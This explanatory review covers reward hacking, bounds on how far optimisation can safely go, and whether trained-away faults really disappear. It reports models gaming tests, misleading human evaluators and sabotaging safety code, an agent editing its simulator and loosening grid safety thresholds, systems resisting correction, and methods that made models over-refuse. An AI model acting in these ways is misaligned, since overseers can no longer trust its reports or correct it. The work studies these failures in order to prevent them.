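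Razin and colleagues collected comparisons only from the starting policy, so their experiment doesn't measure the benefit of collecting more as the policy changes. The earlier experiment on repeated retraining did, and showed diminishing gains. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes adjusting the reward model continuously instead, using the policy's internal activations. These activations differed markedly between normal answers and ones that exploited the reward model. In one case, the reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

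New labels help only if raters can recognise the fault. If the 63 bad outputs contain plausible falsehoods that raters don't check, the raters may prefer them again, and retraining will strengthen the error.

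## What limits on optimisation guarantee that true performance does not fall?

Developers can limit how far a policy moves from the reference policy even if they can't remove every error from the reward model. What this limit guarantees depends on what they know about the errors, including errors on outputs that the reference policy rarely produces.

### When the error has a known range

Take an output's error to be its proxy score minus its true score, and suppose every error lies within a range of width M. If a policy moves K nats from the reference policy, then

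change in average error ≤ M × √(K/2)

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) derives this in two steps. Moving a share of the probability from some outputs to others changes the average error by at most that share times M. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits the share to √(K/2). For example, making a model polite 90% of the time instead of 50% moves 40% of the probability. K is then 0.37 nats, so Pinsker's limit is 43%.

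If the error has a range of 1 (M = 1), its average can rise by at most 0.1 at 0.02 nats, 0.31 for best-of-2 and 0.56 for best-of-4. The limit reaches 1 at 2 nats, or about best-of-19. The average error can never change by more than its range, so the inequality gives developers no useful limit from there on. Gao and colleagues' experiments went to about 10 nats.

The average true score rises by the rise in the average proxy score minus the rise in the average error, so it can't fall if the average proxy score rises by more than M × √(K/2). The same inequality limits the rise in the average proxy score to the range of proxy scores × √(K/2), so the proxy score can rise enough only if the errors have a smaller range than the proxy scores. If proxy and true scores both run from 0 to 1 and the reward model might be completely wrong in either direction, M is 2 and no rise in the proxy score is enough.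 To use the inequality, developers have to know how large the errors can be on any output, measured on the same scale as the scores. They can't learn this from a sample of typical outputs.

Wahi uses the inequality to compare three ways of optimising: changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs and rewriting its prompt. If developers know the largest possible proxy gap at each distance from the reference policy, they can limit the gap by limiting how far a method can move from that policy. The number of draws limits this distance in best-of-n, and developers can measure and penalise KL divergence during training. Limiting a prompt's length gives no comparable protection, because one added line can change behaviour greatly. Wahi describes a prompt change in a production system that raised an AI judge's approval of the system's reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary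 the judge tended to approve. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

A policy that moves further from its starting point doesn't necessarily have a larger proxy gap. In Wahi's example, three equally likely outputs all have a true score of 0, but the proxy gives one of them a score of 1. A policy that moves 0.28 nats towards one of the other outputs reduces the proxy gap from 0.33 to 0.15. Another moves only 0.013 nats, but towards the overrated output, and raises the gap to 0.40.

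### When the error has a heavy tail

Even a very small KL limit may not prevent true performance from falling if a few of the reward model's errors are enormous. Kwa and colleagues prove that if proxy scores are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any average proxy score and any KL limit, however small, some policy achieves that score within that limit.

A policy can raise its average proxy score by producing extremely high-scoring outputs extremely rarely. Suppose an output from the reference policy has a 1 in t³ chance of scoring above t, which is a heavy tail. A new policy copies the reference policy, except that a fraction 10/t of its outputs score above t. This raises the average proxy score by at least 10 points whatever t is. The table compares the new policy's KL divergence from the reference policy in this case with the divergence for a light tail, where the chance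 of scoring above t is exp(−t).

| t | Share of outputs above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. The new policy then behaves almost exactly like the reference policy, so if the true score has a light tail, its average hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call a huge proxy score with no true gain "catastrophic Goodhart".

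The proof shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues still consider catastrophic Goodhart likely in several situations, for example when developers hold KL at a fixed level. Once the proxy score is large, making rare exploits more extreme raises it further, and the policy can stay within the KL limit by giving up quality elsewhere. Capping the reward prevents this but can introduce a new error. For example, a share-trading system with capped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

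To see whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores, Kwa and colleagues tested one with 1.4 billion parameters and another, Starling, with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random text, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's on the Llama text, but Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for the text that Starling would score highest. A policy that produced the best sequence they found in 1% of its outputs would use more than 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03, which makes it a far weaker exploit than the one in the table.

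This is reassuring about two fairly small models, although the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The result is also about scores, whereas the theory is about errors. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them.

Light-tailed errors aren't enough for a guarantee either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of a true score with no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises the average true score without limit. But Gao and colleagues saw true performance fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reward models' errors depend on the quality of the output. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

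### Chi-squared distance

KL divergence is forgiving about rare outputs because it takes the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. Chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself:

χ² = Σ (π(y) − π₀(y))² / π₀(y)

In the heavy-tailed example, raising t from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0024 but increases χ² from 100,000 to 10 million. A chi-squared limit would therefore rule out the exploit. The corresponding inequality is

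change in average error ≤ (standard deviation of the error) × √χ²

The standard deviation here is over the reference policy's outputs, so developers can estimate it from a sample without knowing the largest possible error.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) build on this idea in *Correlated Proxies*. They require a proxy to correlate positively with the true reward over the situations the reference policy encounters and the actions it takes. This excludes absurd proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. They define reward hacking as occurring when optimising such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than the reference policy's, so a mediocre improvement over the reference policy doesn't count. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* points out that this definition is less strict than Skalse and colleagues'.

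Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the proxy reward minus a chi-squared penalty gives a lower limit on the improvement in true reward, and that a better-correlated proxy needs a smaller penalty. Their penalty measures how much two policies differ in the situations they encounter and the actions they take, whereas standard RLHF compares only the probabilities of their actions. A self-driving car that drives like a human except for one wrong turn has almost the same action probabilities as the human but ends up somewhere else.

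They tested the method on traffic control, pandemic response, blood glucose regulation and RLHF. In the traffic simulator, for example, the true objective was a short total commute and the proxy was average speed, which are correlated in ordinary driving. In all four settings, optimising the proxy broke the correlation and left the true reward below the reference policy's, while policies trained with the new penalty improved on it. The chi-squared version also worked across a wider range of penalty strengths than a KL version and often achieved a higher true reward. The researchers estimated the distance between policies with a neural network, so the proof applies only as far as those estimates are accurate.

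### The worst case for a given correlation

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. If G is the gain in average proxy reward, then

true gain ≥ r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

Both gains are in standard deviations under the reference policy. The formula comes from splitting the true reward into a part that follows the proxy and a part unrelated to it. The first part rises by r × G, and in the worst case, any movement that doesn't contribute to the proxy gain reduces the second part as much as possible.

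The following table applies the formula to best-of-n when proxy scores are normally distributed.

| n | Proxy gain | √χ² | Guaranteed true gain, r = 0.9 | Guaranteed true gain, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.81 | 0.80 | −0.25 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.69 | 0.70 | −0.88 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 5.59 | −0.10 | −3.2 |

If the proxy and true scores have a correlation of 0.9, best-of-16 can't do worse than the reference policy on average, but best-of-64 might. With a correlation of 0.5, even best-of-8 might do worse. These losses are the worst case, which may be unlikely. If the two scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, best-of-64 raises the true score by an average of 2.1 standard deviations.

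Developers can estimate r by having experts score a sample of outputs, but the estimate can be badly misleading if the sample misses a rare error. In the medical example at the start, where 1% of answers contained invented citations that the proxy scored highly, the true correlation is 0.93. A sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing none of these errors, in which case the estimate is r = 1 and the formula allows any amount of optimisation. The formula also doesn't cover behaviour that the reference policy never produces, because the correlation places no limit on how bad that behaviour might be.

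Unlike Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty, Liu and colleagues' subtracts G² from χ², so it doesn't penalise movement that directly raises the proxy score. In five simulated environments, the resulting policies had better worst-case rewards than policies trained with the earlier method, which is unsurprising because the new method was designed to improve worst-case reward. They also had higher and steadier average rewards across a wide range of correlations. In another version, the researchers assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of known features, which rules out many implausible worst cases and shows which features the policy is vulnerable to.

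### Coverage and best-of-n

Coverage can also limit regret. If the policy we want to match always gives an answer that the reference policy gives 1% of the time, its coverage coefficient, C, is 100. In general, C equals 1 + χ², and a larger C means the reference policy covers the desired outputs less well.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) studies methods that draw answers from the reference policy and use only the answers' probabilities and proxy scores. Its result, as stated in *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026), is that no such method can guarantee a regret below ¼ × ε × √C, where ε² is the proxy's mean squared error on the reference policy's outputs. With ε = 0.1 and C = 100, this bound is 0.25 points.

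Best-of-n can do much worse. An output with probability 3/n can have an error of ε × √(n/3) without raising the mean squared error above ε², and n draws have at least a 95% chance of including it. The proof in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* gives problems where best-of-n has a regret of at least about 0.17 × ε × √n. When ε = 0.1, this lower bound is 0.17 points for n = 100 and 0.84 for n = 2,500. Drawing more outputs can therefore make the worst case worse with the same reward model.

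A chi-squared penalty avoids this. The method accepts answers with a probability proportional to how far their proxy scores exceed a threshold. An answer 20 points above the threshold is twice as likely to be accepted as an equally common answer 10 points above it. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, those 10 extra points would make it 22,000 times as likely. The chi-squared method guarantees regret within a constant factor of the lowest that any method can guarantee. This guarantee limits regret relative to a chosen policy, but doesn't rule out true performance falling slightly below that of the reference policy.

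Jain and colleagues added random noise to the reward model's scores to protect the privacy of the people whose preferences trained it. The noise also stops best-of-n from always choosing the most overrated answer. With enough draws, the noise has the same effect as a KL penalty, and it can match the best guarantee if the reward model's errors are normally distributed. The right amount of noise is ε/√C, but developers don't know C. In tests on mathematics and general knowledge questions, ordinary best-of-n got worse beyond a certain n, while noisy selection and a private version of the chi-squared method did not.

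### Choosing which outputs to label

Coverage can guide the collection of expert labels too. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, start with a cheap AI judge, collect expert labels on a limited number of outputs, correct the judge and then optimise a policy against it. They prove that

regret ≤ (s/2) × coverage factor × remaining error

Here s is the strength of optimisation, equal to 1 divided by the β in the KL penalty, and regret is calculated with the KL penalty subtracted from performance. The remaining error is the variance of the difference between the corrected judge's scores and the experts' scores, measured on the distribution from which the labelled outputs came, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change it. The coverage factor is the largest ratio of an output's probability after optimisation to its probability of being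 selected for labelling. This maximum is taken across the policy trained on the corrected judge, the policy that training on the true objective would produce, and a range of policies between them.

Suppose optimisation would make a policy produce a bad output half the time. If the labelled outputs come from a reference policy that produces it one time in 1,000, the ratio of the two probabilities is 500, so the coverage factor is at least 500. The ratio for that output falls to 5 if the labelled outputs come from a distribution that produces it one time in 10.

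Developers don't know in advance which outputs optimisation will make more likely. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore consider a set of plausible rewards close to the original judge. For each output, they find the highest probability any policy trained on one of these rewards could give it. Rescaling those probabilities to sum to 1 gives the envelope distribution, which has the smallest possible worst-case coverage factor. To sample from it, they draw outputs from a policy optimised against the original judge and accept the rarer ones more often.

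They illustrate the benefit with a model that has one good answer and many bad ones that the judge overrates. Suppose there are 100 bad answers, which together appear once in 1,000 outputs, and that each label corrects the judge only on the answer labelled. About 1,540 envelope samples would find every bad answer with 95% probability. With 71,000 samples from the reference policy instead, there is a 95% probability that the resulting policy would still give bad answers at least 11% of the time. This assumes that optimising against the uncorrected judge would give bad answers at least half the time. A real judge can generalise from one label to similar answers, so both sample counts are probably too high for real training.

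Correcting the judge with envelope samples reduced reward hacking in experiments on clinical note writing and a controlled sycophancy task, but reward hacking persisted when the correction used reference-policy samples. The guarantee assumes that both the true objective and the corrected judge lie within a chosen distance of the original judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption "typically cannot be verified".

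### The argument that strong optimisation leads to catastrophe

None of these distance limits protects against a system that optimises as hard as it can. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently capable system of this kind will usually cause a catastrophe. Their argument has four main premises.

1. The designers fix a reward in advance, and it depends only on outcomes.
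2. The system learns how its environment works and finds the policy with the highest average proxy reward.
3. Most outcomes are bad, and a capable system pursuing an arbitrary reward does far worse than one acting at random.
4. A capable system can seldom bring about any particular outcome, and knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another.

The third premise is plausible because an untrained robot just falls over, while a superintelligent robot pursuing a random objective might rearrange the world. Marklund and colleagues define "catastrophe" as an average true reward below a threshold that lies between the levels these two robots would achieve.

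They also describe a coding agent that maintains software for an energy grid and is scored on power outages and passed simulation tests. The agent reduces outages by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and it passes more tests by editing the simulator. Its score improves while a serious blackout becomes more likely. Designers could forbid both actions, but they couldn't list every such loophole in advance.

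From these premises, Marklund and colleagues derive a minimum amount of information about the true objective that a safe proxy must contain:

information ≥ D / a

Here a is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable system could bring about any one outcome. D is the KL divergence between two coins. The first lands heads with probability equal to the safety threshold, and the second with probability slightly above the average true reward from pursuing an arbitrary objective. For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If a is one in a billion, the proxy must then contain at least 4 billion bits of information about what the designers want. One comparison between two answers provides at most one bit, although a language model's original training text also contains information about what people want.

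Marklund and colleagues suggest that the real requirement could be millions or billions of terabytes, because describing one outcome might take terabytes. This seems too high, because D measures the information needed to find some safe outcome, which could be far less than a full description requires if many outcomes are safe.

The fourth premise is also doubtful, because people do generalise from one outcome to another. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with the same value, and argue that grouping won't help much if similar outcomes are equally hard to attain. But if the grid could nearly always keep running as it did last year, and the designers valued all the ways of doing so equally, then a would be close to 1 and the minimum would fall from 4 billion bits to about 4. The theorem would no longer show that specifying a safe proxy is impractical, though this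 wouldn't prove the proxy safe. The dispute is therefore largely about whether good outcomes form broad groups that a system can reliably reach.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Even if the designers can communicate very little about the true objective, some proxy and some level of optimisation will do better than the best policy chosen without any information, as long as some of those uninformed policies are better than others. This result supports limiting optimisation but doesn't show where to set the limit. The catastrophe theorem doesn't cover a system that keeps learning what people want as it acts, an approach Marklund and colleagues consider a possible solution.

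### Can anyone locate the breaking point beforehand?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route.

1. Training never satisfies its objective exactly, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and optimisation is imperfect.
2. The objective never fully captures what the developers intend.
3. Without a mathematical description of the resulting gap, developers can't distinguish it from the kind that makes strong optimisation harmful.
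4. They therefore can't locate beforehand the point where further optimisation starts to do harm.
5. Strong optimisation favours capable systems that resist correction, because human control can prevent them from achieving higher scores. The harm may then be irreversible.

They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, but they show only that a gap exists. The third matters more, and Maier and colleagues go beyond it when they say that harmful divergence is plausibly the default, since being unable to rule out harmful divergence doesn't make it likely. Developers also don't need a full description of the gap if they can limit its size. The simplest example is the earlier limit on regret, which is twice the largest error. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a version that limits only the average error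 of each available policy, but cautions that an error that looks small on tested examples may be much larger for policies that optimisation finds.

Even if the fourth premise is true, developers may be able to find a safe place to stop. If the correlation in the earlier table really is 0.9, best-of-16 is safe wherever the breaking point lies. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule works similarly, given a limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Developers can also optimise gradually, measure true performance with fresh human judgements and go back if it falls. This fails if people can't recognise the harm or if the system can prevent them from reversing it, as capable systems might under the fifth premise.

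These replies all require knowing something about the errors that a sample of ordinary outputs can't establish. Maier and colleagues are right that ordinary testing can't certify unlimited optimisation, but it can support a limited amount when the remaining assumptions are plausible. The table lists those assumptions for each result.

| Result | Main assumption | Can developers check it? | Guarantee |
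|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded error (Wahi) | All errors lie within a range of width M | Rarely, unless the range of possible scores is enough | Average error changes by at most M × √(K/2) |
| Uniform error (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*) | Average error is at most ε for every available policy | Not by testing ordinary outputs | Regret is at most 2ε |
| Light tails (Kwa and colleagues) | Errors are light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true score | Tails partly; independence probably fails | Average true score rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens |
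| Correlated proxy (Liu and colleagues) | Correlation r on the reference policy's behaviour, and no behaviour outside it | Partly, with expert labels; rare errors can escape | True gain is at least r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²) |
| Chi-squared selection (*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*) | Known mean squared error and adequate coverage | Error partly; coverage of the desired policy is unknown | Regret is at most a constant times ε × √C |
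| Envelope sampling (Dandapanthula and colleagues) | True objective and corrected judge are close to the original judge | Typically not | Regret is at most (s/2) × coverage factor × remaining error |
| Goldilocks' Law (Marklund and colleagues) | Some of the best uninformed policies are better than others | Plausible, but the right level of optimisation is unknown | Some proxy and level of optimisation beat every uninformed policy |

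## When a measured fault is trained away, has the fault gone?

Developers who find a fault in a model usually train against it and then measure it again. If the new count is lower, the fault may have become rarer everywhere, or only on the developers' own tests. The model may also have replaced it with a different fault. In the medical example, it might misuse citations instead of inventing them.

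Telling these outcomes apart requires a measure that wasn't used in training and doesn't share the errors of the one that was. New questions aren't enough if the same kind of judge marks the answers, as happened in OpenAI's user trial of the GPT-4o update.

### Wrong answers that people approve

Training on human approval should make wrong answers rarer, provided people mark them down. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, another model of the same size wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's unit tests (34 on average), each of which runs the program on a chosen input and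 checks the result.

The researchers trained the reading model against two reward models in separate runs. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other imitated votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. A pilot study showed that people checked each program with only two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest unit tests. This reward's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between different people's verdicts. It was therefore a good proxy for human approval, though not necessarily for correctness.

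Thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, then had three minutes to judge each reading answer. Ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody told them which answers came from the trained model.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
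|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but correctness barely changed. In the top row, the evaluators did worse than chance. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Even so, 90% of these evaluators made more errors.

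Here, training moved risk from errors that people catch to errors that they miss. Suppose a model gets half of its reading questions wrong both before and after training on Chatbot Arena votes. Someone who relied on these evaluators would accept about 35 wrong answers per hundred questions after training, up from 23 before.

When Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models directly on correctness, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The harm therefore came from the proxy, not from reinforcement learning itself.

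The experiment used small models that are now old, and its evaluators worked under tight time limits. Research on newer models has looked at related behaviour but hasn't repeated the experiment. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On one benchmark, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are technically true.

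*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after preference training and found no such effect, though it studied a different behaviour, in which a model appears to comply with a harmful request but deliberately gives a useless answer. Preference-trained models did this slightly less often, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The comparison covered only six models, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. It remains unclear how much approval training makes current models' mistakes harder to spot.

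### Tests that fail correct work and pass incorrect work

Flattery can't raise a solution's score on a programmatic test, but passing the test isn't the same as solving the task. When used as a reward, a test that checks for something the task never mentioned can penalise some correct solutions, and one that checks too little can reinforce incorrect or incomplete work.

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects, has many tests of the strict kind. A model reads a description of a bug and writes a fix, which must pass tests that the model can't see. Three engineers had reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers re-examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64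 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In one case, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description. In another, the tests covered three bugs but the description mentioned only one.

That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If the rest are sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so legitimate improvements could raise it only a little further.

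Models can also solve some of the flawed problems for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the problem didn't mention, but the model's written reasoning included details of when the project had added it. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some problems or their official fixes, which suggests that these were in the training data. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected this exposure rather than programming ability, and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

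It later withdrew that recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the new benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 to be. The engineers considered weak tests the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents' review put this at 4.1%.

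The best pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By the engineers' count, only 65.9% of the tasks were sound, so even if the best model had solved all of those, at least 14 percentage points of its score came from broken tasks. By the agents' count, at least 8 points did. Some of those passes may have been correct solutions that happened to match an overly strict test, and others may have been incomplete fixes that a weak test let through. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

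### How often models cheat

An audit can find bad tests, but it doesn't measure how readily a model exploits them. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this by altering coding benchmarks so the tests contradicted the written instructions. They told the models to put the instructions first, so an honest model would score zero and any pass would count as cheating.

On large tasks adapted from SWE-bench, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one test required the wrong result, and 54% of the time when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong test, it cheated only 2.9% of the time.

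Those figures come from runs with strict instructions, which told models to stop and report a flawed test. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under looser instructions and 1% of the time under the strict ones. Its performance on the original, solvable problems showed no statistically significant change. On the large tasks, however, the strict instructions reduced cheating only from 66% to 54%, so a developer who measured only the short problems would have wrongly thought the fault was almost gone.

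On the large tasks with contradictory tests, letting the model give up and request human help was more effective. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a relatively small loss of performance on the original tasks. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests almost eliminated successful cheating for the models tested, but also made them worse at the original tasks.

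Cheating can also make it impossible to tell how capable a model is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counted a model as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the evaluation or used a strategy that the task ruled out.

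| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Outside METR's reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. Even the lowest could be too high if some cheating went undetected. It could also be too low, because the model might have been capable of honestly solving some of the tasks it cheated on. Developers who looked only at the pass rate would see the largest number and couldn't tell how much of it reflected completed work.

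### Effects beyond the task

A model that learns to cheat on tests may also behave badly elsewhere. Wang and colleagues describe evidence that training on apparently harmless shortcuts can lead a model to deceive and to conceal its intentions, behaviour that later safety training doesn't always remove.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals, although nobody had trained it to do either. When the researchers asked it to work on a safety research project's code, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

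The researchers then applied ordinary safety training, using prompts that resembled chatbot conversations. Afterwards the model behaved well in similar conversations, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks. More varied safety training worked better, and so did preventing the cheating in the first place.

When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated on almost every task, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. They think a model that has permission to cheat doesn't learn to associate cheating with other wrongdoing. Anyone who measured only the cheating rate would have concluded that the intervention had failed completely.

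The experiment shows that a fault's rate during training can be a poor guide to the risk outside training. It doesn't show how often ordinary training has these effects, because the researchers taught the model about cheating and chose tasks where cheating would work.

### Reductions that held on other tests

Training can also reduce a fault well beyond the tests that guided it. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) reports that an AI agent reduced sycophancy, political bias and compliance with one type of jailbreak (a harmful request disguised to get past a model's safety training), as measured by evaluations aimed at the same faults.

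A larger Anthropic study followed in August. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used AI agents to develop training methods against ten faults, including sycophancy, deception, hallucination and reward hacking. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed methods, and tested each one by training a small open model for about half an hour. They knew which benchmarks would determine their score but never saw the questions.

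Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. They combined the scores from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the corresponding root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. The agents therefore couldn't do well by fixing a fault on one benchmark and ignoring the others.

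The researchers kept another benchmark hidden from the agents throughout. In the case of sycophancy, for example, the agents worked with single questions and requests for advice or feedback, while the hidden benchmark had users push back over several turns. For all ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

The researchers then used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, and a judge scores the worst behaviour in the conversation. Petri is a cleaner test than the hidden benchmark, which they had used to help choose the methods to audit. The chosen methods reduced the fault for almost every combination of fault and conversation length. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

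These reductions are real when measured independently. According to Anthropic's summary, the best automated method closed 85% of the gap on the deception benchmarks (82% in the paper's appendix), compared with 20% for human researchers. The human researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and could not test and revise it, so the comparison is better evidence of the value of repeated testing than of who has better ideas.

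### Why several benchmarks worked better than one

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with only one benchmark to show what the others contributed. They chose prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions planted in a document or web page. The agents' winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark that guided it. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse by 11.9% on the other, so the model remained about as vulnerable as before.

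They found the same with jailbreaks. Three teams each tried to improve their score on a different benchmark, and all succeeded. When the researchers tested each team's best method on three benchmarks the team hadn't used, the average change in score was close to zero.

Near the top of the rankings, higher benchmark scores also brought little or no further improvement in the audits. For deception, the researchers audited four methods from different points in the rankings. The untrained model had an average Petri score of 7.5 out of 10, where lower is better. A middle-ranking method reduced this to 5.4 and the winning method to 5.7, a difference within the margin of error. The lowest-ranked of the four scored 8.1, worse than the untrained model, even though it had slightly improved the benchmark score. For prompt injection, the middle-ranking method improved the result by 6.2 points, compared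 with 6.6 for the winner. With only four methods audited per fault, it's hard to say whether the gains stop or just become too small to detect.

### What the reductions cost

A model can avoid helping with harmful requests by refusing almost everything. In the jailbreak experiments, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap and the accepted ones only 28.6%, but the worst of the rejected methods left the model complying with just 6% of harmless requests. If they had looked only at the safety score, Chen and colleagues would have chosen methods that made the model much less useful.

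The same trade-off appeared when twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of harm at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring method scored 48 out of 100 but failed the check on refusals. The best method that passed scored 22. Of the 73 methods that failed the checks, 69 made the model refuse too much. Reducing one harm didn't generally increase another, though. About a third of all the methods reduced all ten harms, and only two methods made any harm significantly worse. Petri's scores guided this search, so they aren't independent evidence, unlike the earlier audits.

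Training the faults away also seems to have made the models worse at following instructions, a smaller loss that the checks did not flag. In the main experiments, the researchers tested general knowledge, mathematics and the ability to follow precise instructions, such as a request for a particular format. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten faults, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. None of the drops was large enough to fail the check, which could reliably detect only falls of about 11 to 13 points. But if each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all ten falling would be about one in a thousand. Several of the runs started from the same model, so they aren't fully independent and the true odds are less extreme. Whether lower risk on the measured faults justifies less reliable instruction-following depends on what people use the model for.

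The agents were also optimising a proxy, and the researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts.

### Faults without a test

Automated researchers can only work on a fault that someone has already learned to measure, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that new or rare faults may have no benchmark. They also acknowledge that they didn't check whether their gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Even a familiar fault can have more than one cause. Chen and colleagues note that a model that lies under pressure may need a different fix from one that lies when told to, and their hidden deception benchmark covered only lying under pressure.

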